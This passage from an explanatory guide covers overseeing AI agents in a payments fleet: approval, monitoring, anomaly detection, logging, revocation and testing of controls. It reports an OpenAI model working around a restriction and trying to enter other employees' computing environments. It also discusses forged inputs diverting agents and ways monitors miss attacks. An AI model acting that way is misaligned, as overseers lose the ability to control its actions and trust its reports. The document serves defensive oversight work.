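The last row shows how many organisations would naturally set up escalation, with the model letting safe actions run and sending suspicious ones to a person. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the model blocked, so giving them the final decision would have reversed most of the blocks. A warning from the model might have made them more careful, but the study didn't test that. Even so, a person who can overrule a block should have to give a reason, and the company should not let anyone overrule blocks on the worst actions. Auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve certain blocked actions, including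 sending secrets outside the organisation.

These figures may not carry over to a trained reviewer who receives a few serious requests. The testers saw the dangerous command while doing other work on a project that wasn't theirs, and almost all the other prompts were harmless. A clerk who maintains supplier records would review bank-detail changes as part of the job, with the evidence on screen and a phone number for Northgate. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, volunteers using the best screen stopped about three-quarters of unsafe requests. If the clerk did as well on the actions that the model missed, about 27 in 1,000 harmful actions would get through instead of 104.

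That estimate is optimistic because the volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a clerk would. Sending people fewer requests doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, participants blocked no more overreach when a model filtered their requests first.

The model's 89% is just as uncertain for payments. A forged letter leads to a request that matches what Ortiz asked for, and nothing in the tool call marks it as dangerous, so a trained person should still review every bank-detail change, whatever the model decides. Anthropic likewise recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The model is more useful for the other 1,900 daily write actions, which nobody has time to check.

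### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that Claude Code users rely more on this method as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. The data predate auto mode, so automatic approval didn't yet include auto mode's reviewer.

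Anthropic reasonably interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the study didn't measure how many harmful actions they prevented. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who approve each step in advance have less need to interrupt, so the increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are more careful.

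In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with coding agents, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Someone who cares mainly about the goal can notice that the agent is heading the wrong way without reading every command.

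An agent can also stop itself. In one study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses are useful when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, but the study doesn't establish that it stopped at the right moments. An agent diverted by a hidden instruction may not stop at all.

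Interrupting an agent works only if there is time to do it. The payment fleet makes a tool call every 1.4 seconds, and a change to an account number is complete as soon as the accounting system accepts it. The company can allow time by holding payments to a newly changed account until the next morning. Someone could then cancel a payment before the money leaves, if an alert or a daily report identifies which payments to check.

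## Detecting unusual agent behaviour

An overnight hold on payments gives the company time to cancel a fraudulent one, but somebody has to notice it first. Behavioural analytics compares an agent's recorded actions with its expected behaviour to find misuse. It can catch misuse that every earlier control allowed, such as a long series of improper payments that each had a valid credential, but it can only use what the company has logged.

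### What to log for each action

A complete log entry for agent 17's change to Northgate Paper's account number might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and transaction number | 10:42; 88213 | Which entries in other systems belong to the same change |
| Agent | payments-017, with the versions of its model and instructions | Which other agents may have the same fault |
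| Delegating user | m.ortiz | Who made the request |
| Task | "Record the new bank details in Northgate's letter" | Whether the action fits the request |
| Tool and arguments | Update supplier; replace the account ending 8603 with one ending 4471 | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Credential | The token's number, scope and expiry, but not the token | What else a thief could have done with it |
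| Policy decision | Hold for approval; rule 12, version 5 | Whether a rule was missing or wrong |
| Approval | Reviewer's name, 11:05, copy of the screen | What the reviewer knew |
| Result | Accounting system accepted the change at 11:05 | Whether anything needs reversing |

The log should include refused calls too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a restriction.

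Detection is much less accurate when logs omit the arguments of tool calls, which companies may want to leave out for privacy. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.64 when it had little more than tool names and response lengths, and 0.917 when it had the text of the arguments and responses. Most of the attacks changed what the agent sent or received rather than which tools it called. Restricting who can read the log is better than removing the details.

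The enforcement point should write the log, because it handles the actual call and already has the policy decision and the approval. The model generates the agent's own account, which may omit a call or describe it wrongly, and a hidden instruction could cause the agent to report something harmless instead. The agent should not have permission to edit the log.

The company can compare the enforcement point's log with the accounting system's own log every night to catch a thief who bypasses the enforcement point. If a change appears only in the accounting system's log, somebody used a credential by another route.

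A log of tool calls may not show why an agent acted. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a detection system that Uber uses for its employees' AI agents. They argue that a gateway between the agent and its tools captures too little because it misses the user's request and the agent's reasoning. Their software collects both from files that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on employees' computers. This context can be valuable, but an intruder on the same computer could alter the files. The company should therefore treat an agent's reasoning as a clue to its purpose, and rely on records from the enforcement point to establish what it did.

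There is little research on how to design such records. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found only one on recording and auditing what agents execute.

### Five ways to look for misuse

| Method | What might raise an alert about agent 17 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | More than five bank-detail changes in a day | Anything nobody thought to write a rule for |
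| Baseline for each agent | Eight changes when it usually makes two | A single harmful change; misuse that grows slowly |
| Comparison with similar agents | Nine changes when the other 49 agents average two | A fault that affects the whole fleet |
| Model of action sequences | A payment drafted before the delivery check | Harmful values in a normal sequence |
| Review of whole sessions by another model | Work that doesn't match Ortiz's request | Harm that looks like part of the task |

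Fixed rules are the easiest to explain and test. But their limits are arbitrary, and a fraudster who learns that the limit is five changes can avoid detection by making four.

A baseline replaces the arbitrary limit with one based on the agent's own history. If agent 17 averages two bank-detail changes a day and the changes occur independently, it will make eight or more by chance on about one day in 900. With 50 such agents, an alert set at eight changes would give a false alarm about once every 18 working days, which is tolerable.

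Setting the threshold is harder when the baseline covers many kinds of behaviour at once. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation of 17 agents, seven of which had altered behaviour. The detector flagged only those seven. With a different threshold calculation, it also flagged three of the ten normal agents, although their behaviour had not changed.

A new agent has no history, so the company has to compare it with similar agents. If x is its number of changes, and m and s are the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) for the others, its score is

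z = (x − m) / s.

If the other 49 agents average two changes with a standard deviation of 1.4, an agent that makes nine is five standard deviations above the average, which is very unusual. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses a similar comparison, and leaves the run being scored out of the average because an extreme run would raise the average and so look less unusual. This method works well in a busy season, when every agent's count rises. It fails if a faulty update goes to all 50 agents at once, because none of them will stand out.

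Counts ignore the order of events. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a system that learns the normal order from gateway logs:

1. It arranges the agent's tools into levels, according to which tools usually follow which.
2. It splits past runs into short units that respect those levels.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs.
4. For a new run, the system first checks the order of the calls. If the order is normal, it checks whether the conditions hold.

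Agent 17 might be expected to read an invoice, find the purchase order, check the delivery and then draft a payment. Drafting the payment before checking the delivery would break the expected sequence, while paying a supplier that the invoice doesn't name would violate the conditions.

A model that reviews whole sessions can consider the user's request as well. Uber's system uses a quick model to screen each event and pass anything doubtful to a more thorough one, which looks up the tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a support ticket and an agent that then reads login keys and contacts an outside website. This kind of review can take account of what happened after an action ran, unlike model reviewers that decide beforehand. But the model reads text that an attacker may have written, which could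 mislead it too.

A skilfully forged letter from Northgate would probably get past all five methods, because agent 17 would make one change, in the usual order, at Ortiz's request.

### When normal behaviour changes

A baseline describes past behaviour, so it goes out of date when the agent's work changes. At the end of the year, agent 17 might handle three times as many invoices. New instructions might require it to check every order twice, and a new model might use different tools for the same job. These changes are all legitimate, but any of them could raise alerts. Baselines should be steadier for agents whose developers fix the sequence of steps than for agents whose models choose the steps, which Kim and colleagues classify as the most flexible.

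Some changes have no obvious cause. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) measured an agent's stability in successive batches and found that most of the changes occurred between batches with no recorded software release. A change to the agent's settings or stored prompts might have gone live without appearing in the code history. The paper describes these changes only as unexplained by the change log, since the agent itself may not have caused them.

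The remedy is to record more than software releases. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the approval of every change to an agent's standing instructions or the settings that control its model's output, and tracking changes in the supplier's model. An analyst could then see that agent 17 began to behave differently an hour after someone edited its instructions.

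For a planned change, the payment company could update five agents first and compare them with the other 45. Letting the baseline update itself is convenient but risky, because misuse that grows slowly will become part of it. TraceAegis has a related weakness because new data can add to the tool relationships it has learned but can't remove any. An old or harmful sequence in the training logs would stay acceptable until somebody rebuilt the model.

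The detector can also change, so Li and colleagues keep the versions of its models and prompts fixed and rerun a set of tests before updating either.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 2 of the fleet's 20,000 daily tool calls are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. It will raise

0.90 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts

and

0.005 × 19,998 ≈ 100 false alerts

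a day. The share of alerts that are real is therefore 1.8 / 101.8, or about 1.8%. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 17 hours a day to investigate, and analysts who find nothing in the first 50 are likely to pay less attention to the rest.

The detector is decent, but harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1. To make half of the alerts real without missing more harmful calls, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless calls. A higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but *LumiMAS* (2025) explains that it would also miss more real anomalies.

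The company can also change what it counts. Suppose each session has 20 calls, so there are 1,000 sessions a day, and the two harmful calls are write actions in different sessions.

| Approach | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every call | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Group the alerts by session, if false ones are scattered | 95 | 1.8 | 1.9% |
| Group the alerts by session, if false ones come in fives | 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
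| Score write actions only | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Score each session once, with the same error rates | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |

Grouping helps only when several false alerts have the same cause, such as an unusual but genuine supplier. False alerts in large computer systems often share a cause. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes software that cut one online gaming platform's alerts by 95%, from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. That still leaves about ten a minute, so the software also has to summarise the alerts and pick out those that need a person's attention.

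Restricting alerts to write actions cuts the work by nine-tenths but misses an agent that reads the whole supplier list for no reason. A sensible compromise is to score all write actions and add a few fixed rules for the most sensitive reads.

Scoring whole sessions gives the best result in the table because there are fewer harmless items to flag. However, the last row assumes that a session detector can match an error rate of 0.5%, which published tests suggest is difficult.

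### Tests on agents' action sequences

The most relevant test for the payment fleet involved an agent that handled purchase requests for an imaginary car manufacturer. Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half used a familiar sequence with details that no longer made sense. TraceAegis's performance depended heavily on the underlying model. With a good model, it caught 93.3% of the abnormal runs, and the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal ones. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, it caught 71% and wrongly flagged about 22%.

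Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model on 80,851 examples, about 90% of which concerned attacks. It answered 74% of a set of security questions correctly but was nearly useless on actual logs, where it flagged 10 of 15 harmless workflows as malicious and the other 5 as suspicious. One false alarm was for an agent that queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it. Telling the model, with examples, that most business workflows are harmless made no difference. The sample is tiny, but a plausible cause is that the training data included too little normal work for the model to learn to recognise it.

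| Test data | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent (TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B) | 93.3% | About 6% |
| 30 workflow logs (attack-trained language model) | 60% | 67% |
| RAS-Eval (decision-tree detector) | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench (decision-tree detector) | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| ADR-Bench (Uber's system) | 67% | 0% |

Zavrak produced the RAS-Eval and ATBench results with the same method, which combines many simple decision trees. RAS-Eval has longer sessions, and most of its attacks alter both the agent's inputs and the tools' outputs. ATBench has short sessions and subtler attacks. At the RAS-Eval error rates, the payment fleet's 1,000 daily sessions would produce about 71 false alerts and 1.9 true ones. At the ATBench rates, they would produce about 273 false alerts and 1.3 true ones.

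Another of the detectors caught 87% of the RAS-Eval attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that altered just the inputs. This is more worrying for payments, because replacing one account number with another changes only the inputs. The figures come from a single run with only 57 input-only attacks, so the exact rate for those attacks is uncertain.

Some published scores are also inflated because the detector was trained and tested on the same tasks. In Zavrak's tests, a detector without access to the arguments or responses scored 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, and 0.640 when they didn't. In the first case, it had partly learned which tools went with which task. A buyer should ask for results on tasks that weren't in the detector's training data.

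Another problem is that researchers often test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on such sets for a model of action sequences. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alerts that are correct. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal runs would score 0.90 on a balanced set, but it would raise about 100 false alerts a day in the payment fleet. However, the model takes only 32 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough to use while an agent is still working.

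*TrajAD* (2026) finds that general-purpose models struggle to recognise anomalies in agent runs. However, it creates these anomalies by altering correct runs, for example with invalid inputs or endless loops, so they may not be realistic. Real misuse might be easier or harder to spot.

### Results from real deployments

Uber's system has had the most thorough published trial outside a laboratory. It ran for more than ten months, reached over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 sessions a day. It found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company. Uber used these findings to build a separate layer that blocks such leaks, and Li and colleagues report that 97.2% of the leaks it flagged were real. That figure does not cover the two-stage detector's alerts about attacks.

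Nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed at Uber, because no complete list of attacks exists. On ADR-Bench, a set of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks based on Uber's records, it missed a third of the attacks. It raised no false alarms there, but with so few harmless tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, accepted missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms because every alert starts an expensive investigation.

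Testers at a technology company also tried TraceAegis on a working system, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. They planted 140 abnormal sequences in the agent's work, and TraceAegis detected 132. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only planted anomalies, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

OpenAI has deployed session review on a much larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor for the company's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, as well as other cases. This is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice. At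 that stage, the monitor reviewed actions after they had happened.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company moved further towards monitoring sequences of actions. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for long periods sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. In one case it openly stated that it was working around a restriction. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session, checks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the work and alert the user. The user can let the model continue if the alert is mistaken.

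To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments for no good reason. Some companies would take that more seriously. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The company says it deliberately made the first version cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, although it could only report what it had detected.

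### How long misuse can go unnoticed

Even companies that build AI agents can take weeks to discover what those agents have done. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models dating back to April. Anthropic may have discovered them earlier, so the dates don't give the exact delay, and two cases can't establish a typical one.

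In six weeks, the payment fleet would carry out about 60,000 write actions. If the company kept its logs for only 30 days, the entry for the first bad payment would be gone before anyone looked for it. Keeping them for at least a year would also preserve records of fraud that is discovered only when a supplier or an auditor checks the accounts.

Some of the delay comes from the detection schedule. Uber's software collects its records once an hour, and Zavrak's detector waits until a session is over. Either schedule would be fast enough for payments that the company holds overnight, provided the analysis finishes before the morning release and the alert reaches someone who can suspend the agent. A payment that leaves immediately would be gone before either system could flag it, so the company should immediately pay only amounts it could afford to lose.

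## Withdrawing access and retiring agents

Shutting down an agent's program after a confirmed alert may leave its authority intact. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an operator cancels an agent's task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. A remote worker can still carry out the action because a queue on another system has already accepted the agent's message.

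### Stopping an agent

1. Hold new actions. The enforcement point stops agent 17's calls, and the authorization server issues no more credentials to it or its sub-agents.
2. Revoke existing credentials, including refresh tokens, and have each service refuse requests that depend on them.
3. Stop the sub-agents. Save their working files first, because these may disappear when the programs end.
4. Deal with actions in progress. List queued payments, scheduled jobs and requests with no confirmed result, and cancel whatever hasn't taken effect.
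5. Preserve the logs, along with the agent's instructions and settings, before anyone starts correcting records.
6. Undo what can be undone, such as restoring Northgate's old account number.

The second half of step 2 is easy to forget. In three of Zhu and Wang's test runs, the operator only cancelled the task or only stopped new authority from being issued, and an action scheduled earlier still took effect. When the receiving service also refused the old authority, it rejected the action, even after a restart. All 17 test cases ended as expected, but none involved real outside services.

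It can also be hard to tell when the agent's work has stopped. The accounting system might report an empty queue just before it receives a message that another service has already sent. Zhu and Wang's method therefore matches every message sent with a record of what happened to it. It then reports that the old authority can cause no further actions, that some work is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never counts a timeout as success.

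Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. If the outcome of an invoice payment is unknown, revocation blocks a retry, but the first attempt may have gone through. The company should treat the invoice as possibly paid until the payment service confirms the outcome. Otherwise, another agent may pay it again.

Some effects of an agent's actions are permanent. A bank may be able to return a mistaken payment, but the disclosure of a confidential price list cannot be undone.

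### Suspension, revocation and retirement

| | What changes | When to use it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The enforcement point holds the agent's actions | An alert that nobody has investigated yet | Lift the hold |
| Revocation | Particular credentials or delegations stop working | A stolen token, or a task that no longer needs the access | Issue new ones after a fresh check |
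| Retirement | The agent's identity, accounts and remaining access are removed | The agent has no further purpose, or nobody can trust it again | Register a new agent |

South warns that after an agent's credentials are revoked, it may still be registered and other systems may still trust it. An attacker could use that registration and trust to obtain new credentials, so revocation alone is not enough when an agent is permanently retired.

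### Getting a revocation to the services

A company can withdraw an agent's access by letting its token expire, having services check the token's status at every call, or sending services a signal when it revokes the token.

| Method | Delay after the revocation takes effect centrally | Dependence on a central service |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | Up to the token's remaining lifetime | Only when the agent needs a new token |
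| Check at every call | Almost none, unless the service stores earlier answers | Every call needs a reply |
| Send a signal | As long as the signal takes to arrive and the service takes to act | The sender must work when the revocation happens |

Waiting for tokens to expire is the simplest method because the accounting system can verify a signed token by itself. Checking the token's status on every call would require 20,000 lookups a day for the payment fleet. That is a light load, but if the status service fails, the accounting system must either refuse every call or accept tokens that the company may have revoked. Storing each answer for a minute reduces the disruption from short outages, but revocations may then take up to a minute longer to take effect.

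Signals avoid most of these lookups. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about access. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. CAEP events include a revoked session, a changed credential, a changed detail in a token, and a move between low, medium and high risk. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies that the events can concern "human or robotic users".

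If the company revoked agent 17's session, its identity provider could send the first of these events to the accounting system. The event can include the revocation time, so the accounting system could measure how late the event arrived. Short expiry times are a useful backup because the token keeps working if the event is lost or the accounting system doesn't act on it.

Both sides must also support the same events. CAEP's list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, although two systems can agree to add them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products, but it is still a draft. The foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided on 15 September to revise the draft and restart the reviews.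 These take 75 days, so the profile can't become final before late November.

According to South, revoking tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves, such as Macaroons, is still a largely unsolved problem. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token limited to five calls, for example, allows at most five harmful calls, even if it is revoked late.

### How far an agent gets before it stops

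Suppose the company needs 4 minutes to detect that agent 17 is misbehaving and 6 minutes to decide to stop it. The decision takes 1 more minute to reach the authorization server. If agent 17 obtained a new 10-minute token just before the decision arrived, it can keep working for another 10 minutes.

| | Wait for expiry | Check at every call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decision | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
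| Propagation | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Remaining token life | 10 minutes | None |
| Total | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Further tool calls | About 17 | About 9 |
| Further write actions | About 2 | About 1 |

Agent 17 makes 400 calls in a 480-minute day, so the number of further calls is

400 / 480 × 21 ≈ 17

if the company waits for expiry. A signal that arrives within the one-minute propagation time would do as well as checking every call.

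These totals assume one agent working at its normal speed. If a faulty update affected all 50 agents, they would make about 875 calls in 21 minutes, including about 88 write actions. A thief with a usable copy of the token could send requests much faster, so in that case limits on the number and value of payments matter more than faster revocation.

Once the company checks every call, the longest remaining delay is the wait for a person's decision. Suspending the agent automatically when an alert arrives would cut the total delay to 5 minutes, or about 4 calls. This would sometimes stop an agent that was working properly, but the fleet would lose little working time if false alerts are rare. Five false alerts a day, each pausing an agent for six minutes, would take up 30 of the fleet's 24,000 daily agent-minutes. Revocation and retirement can wait for a person's decision because they are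 harder to reverse.

The minutes in this example are invented, and real delays can be far longer. In the Salesloft Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation of the tokens.

### Revoking one delegation when agents share a sub-agent

Suppose agents 17 and 18 work for different clerks and both use the same sub-agent to read suppliers' letters. If the company withdraws agent 17's delegation to the sub-agent and cancels everything below it, agent 18 loses a sub-agent it is still authorized to use.

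Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, avoid this by revoking a single delegation. They represent the delegations as arrows in a graph G, starting from trusted sources of authority. If reach(G) is the set of agents connected to such a source by valid arrows, and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

The backslash means "leaving out". The sub-agent keeps its authority because agent 18 still delegates to it, which keeps it in the second set. This rule assumes that one valid path is enough, so it wouldn't suit an action that needs two people's approval. The company also has to apply the rule to each permission separately, because agent 18's permission to have Harwood's letters read doesn't justify the sub-agent keeping access to Northgate's.

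The rule determines which agents may continue, but it doesn't settle which jobs they may continue. The sub-agent may still be working on a letter from agent 17. Under Zhu and Wang's method, it can continue that job only if the system explicitly links the job to other authority that is still valid and sufficient. Without this requirement, agent 17's work could continue under agent 18's authority.

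During an incident, the company may need to revoke several delegations at once. If it withdraws the delegations from both agent 17 and agent 18, the sub-agent should lose all its authority. But software that evaluates the two withdrawals separately will find another valid path each time and leave the sub-agent running. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The software has to remove all the withdrawn delegations first and then check which agents still have a valid path.

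The researchers also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals using records from 500 runs of agent workflows:

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result |
|---|---|
| VERA | 100% |
| Cancel everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% |
| Cancel only within one organisation | 49.0% |

In the 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time, while cancelling everything below the point of withdrawal never did. The method limited to one organisation left agents in other organisations with authority they should have lost. The researchers used VERA's own rule to define the right result, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The runs also came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, so the percentages don't show how often these errors occur in real companies.

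VERA took about 2 milliseconds to identify the affected agents in a graph of 2,000, and about half a second to verify the signed evidence. Those times exclude delivering the revocation to other services.

### Authority that lapses when circumstances change

Agent 17 may need to lose access even if nobody has attacked it. Suppose the company lets it schedule payments of up to €5,000 because it passed a set of tests, and the model provider then replaces the model. The test results came from the old model and may not apply to the new one. Adding a tool or rewriting the agent's instructions can also make the results out of date.

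Shajari calls the approach to this problem assurance-conditioned continuous authorization. Evidence can support an agent's authority only if it is authentic, in date and applicable to the agent's current model, tools and environment. A policy then sets the agent's limits, which cannot exceed a ceiling chosen by the person or organisation that authorised the agent.

After a change, the company could restrict the agent to drafting payments until it passes new tests. It could also let the agent keep only the permissions that existing evidence still supports. If the original tests explicitly covered the new model, the company might not need to change anything.

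Shajari tested the approach with a simulated trading agent:

- Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, although the paper doesn't report the new limits.
- When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been tested, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. It could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its authority returned when the market did.
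- Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on its authority.
- With the same evidence, a cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and banned live trading, while a more permissive one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

As the last result illustrates, evidence alone doesn't determine the right limit, so someone at the payment company still has to decide how much an agent with untested software may spend.

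These tests show that the mechanism works as designed in one simulated setting, but not that it prevents losses. Someone must specify in advance which evidence depends on which conditions, and the system can't respond to a change it doesn't detect. If a provider replaces agent 17's model without notice, the agent will keep its old limit. The agent may also behave better during tests than at work, which would make the evidence misleading even if it seems to apply.

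Recalculating the agent's authority took about 4 millionths of a second in a separate benchmark that excluded networks and databases. Neither this figure nor VERA's timings measure how long a company needs to withdraw a deployed agent's access from start to finish.

### Retiring an agent for good

The company should retire an agent when its purpose ends, a replacement takes over, nobody will own it, or an intruder has compromised its identity. Long inactivity is a good reason to ask the owner whether the agent is still needed, but some agents run only at the end of the year.

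The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many applications. Companies already use it to close employees' accounts when they leave. South describes a draft extension that gives an agent its own type of record, with an owner and group memberships. Deleting that record would start the agent's removal from every connected application, and the identity provider could also use Shared Signals to tell other organisations about the removal.

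To retire agent 17, the company could:

1. Follow the stop procedure, even if nothing has gone wrong.
2. Transfer any files, unfinished work and scheduled jobs that somebody still needs.
3. Delete the agent's identity through SCIM, and by hand in applications that don't support it.
4. Remove its name from access lists, and cancel its workload registration and OAuth grants.
5. Search for leftovers, such as API keys in configuration files, timers, and automatic callbacks from other services.
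6. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.
7. Mark the agent as retired in the inventory, and keep its logs.

Deleting the agent's account may leave API keys that a service issued directly still working, so the company should check these keys separately. The company should also never reuse the name "payments-017". A new agent with that name could inherit access from a forgotten list, and investigators might confuse the two agents' actions.

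When an employee leaves, the right response depends on that person's connection with the agent. If Maria Ortiz leaves, agent 17 should lose the authority she delegated to it but can keep working for other clerks. If the head of accounts payable leaves, her deputy becomes the agent's owner and should review its access. If no successor has accepted ownership by her last day, the company should suspend the agent and set a date to retire it.

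When an agent runs under an employee's own login, the company should move the agent to a separate identity before the employee leaves, then close the employee's account on schedule. Otherwise, closing the account stops the agent without warning, and leaving it open preserves the former employee's access.

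## Testing the controls and meeting outside requirements

Trying a retired agent's old credentials is a simple way to test a control. The other controls need tests too, because a settings page can show that a control is switched on even if agents can bypass it. NIST advises organisations preparing for agents to evaluate their identity practices against current standards. An auditor or board member should also ask for measurements.

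### A test for each control

| Control | Test | Measure | Result that shows the control exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Search for agents that nobody registered | Unregistered agents ÷ all agents found | Unregistered agents can still get credentials |
| Identity | Trace a sample of write actions | Actions traced to the right agent and requester ÷ actions sampled | The log shows only a shared account |
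| Temporary credentials | Count what idle agents can do | Write permissions that work with no task running ÷ all write permissions assigned | Idle agents have the same access as busy ones |
| Permission tiers | Send forbidden calls by every available route | Forbidden calls that ran ÷ forbidden calls sent | Forbidden calls run whenever they avoid the enforcement point |
| Human approval | Plant harmful requests among real ones | Planted requests approved ÷ planted requests decided | Reviewers approve planted and genuine requests at about the same rate |
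| Detection | Stage misuse with dummy records | Cases that someone acted on in time ÷ cases staged | Alerts arrive, but nobody opens them |
| Revocation | Time an unannounced drill | Services that refused the agent within the target time ÷ services it could reach | The agent's program stops, but its credentials still work |

A result such as "12 unregistered agents" is hard to interpret without the total number of agents, because 12 could be a fifth of the fleet or 1% of it.

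The search for unregistered agents should use a source that the inventory team doesn't rely on. The tester can also start ten harmless agents in different places, such as a laptop and a cloud project, and count how many the company's routine search finds. This can reveal gaps in that search that the capture-recapture estimate would miss.

The best time to count standing privileges is when no agent has a task. If each of the 50 payment agents can edit notes, edit quantities, draft payments and change bank details, there are 200 permissions to test. While the agents are idle, the tester tries each permission on a dummy supplier, using whatever credentials the agent's program still holds. If 12 work, 6% of the permissions are standing. If all 200 work, the company has probably added temporary credentials without removing the permanent ones. The identity provider's records are a poor substitute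 for this test because they may omit some keys.

For the enforcement point, a test program should send the forbidden calls itself. If the tester asks an agent to delete a ledger and the model refuses, the call never reaches the enforcement point. The program should try the following on a copy of the accounting system:

- the forbidden call in its plainest form
- the same action through another tool or a sub-agent
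- a payment just over the limit, and two payments that exceed it only when added together
- a call sent straight to the accounting system with the agent's credential
- any of these calls while the enforcement point is switched off

Tests should also include permitted calls, to check that the enforcement point lets them through. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so even one forbidden call that runs reveals a gap that somebody has to close. The company should also report the share of its "ask first" and "never" rules that have at least one test, because passing tests on five of 40 rules leaves the other 35 untested.

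A revocation drill should cover the parts of an agent's work that are easiest to forget, so the tester first gives a test agent a sub-agent, a refresh token and a dummy payment scheduled for later. The agent then sends a harmless call to every service once a second. The tester raises an alert without telling the responding staff in advance, and records the times of the alert, the decision to revoke, the revocation and the last call each service accepts. These times show which step caused most of the delay. The dummy payment must also be blocked. The company should report the time for the slowest service, because an average could hide a service that kept accepting calls for an hour.

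### Planting harmful requests among real ones

Fixed rules should never let a forbidden call through, but people and models will make some mistakes. The company can estimate how often by planting requests that ought to fail:

1. Someone who doesn't review changes prepares requests with different faults, such as a miscopied account number, a forged letter or a missing phone confirmation.
2. Each request names a real supplier, because experienced reviewers would recognise an invented one. The new account belongs to the company itself, so a payment made by mistake wouldn't reach an outsider.
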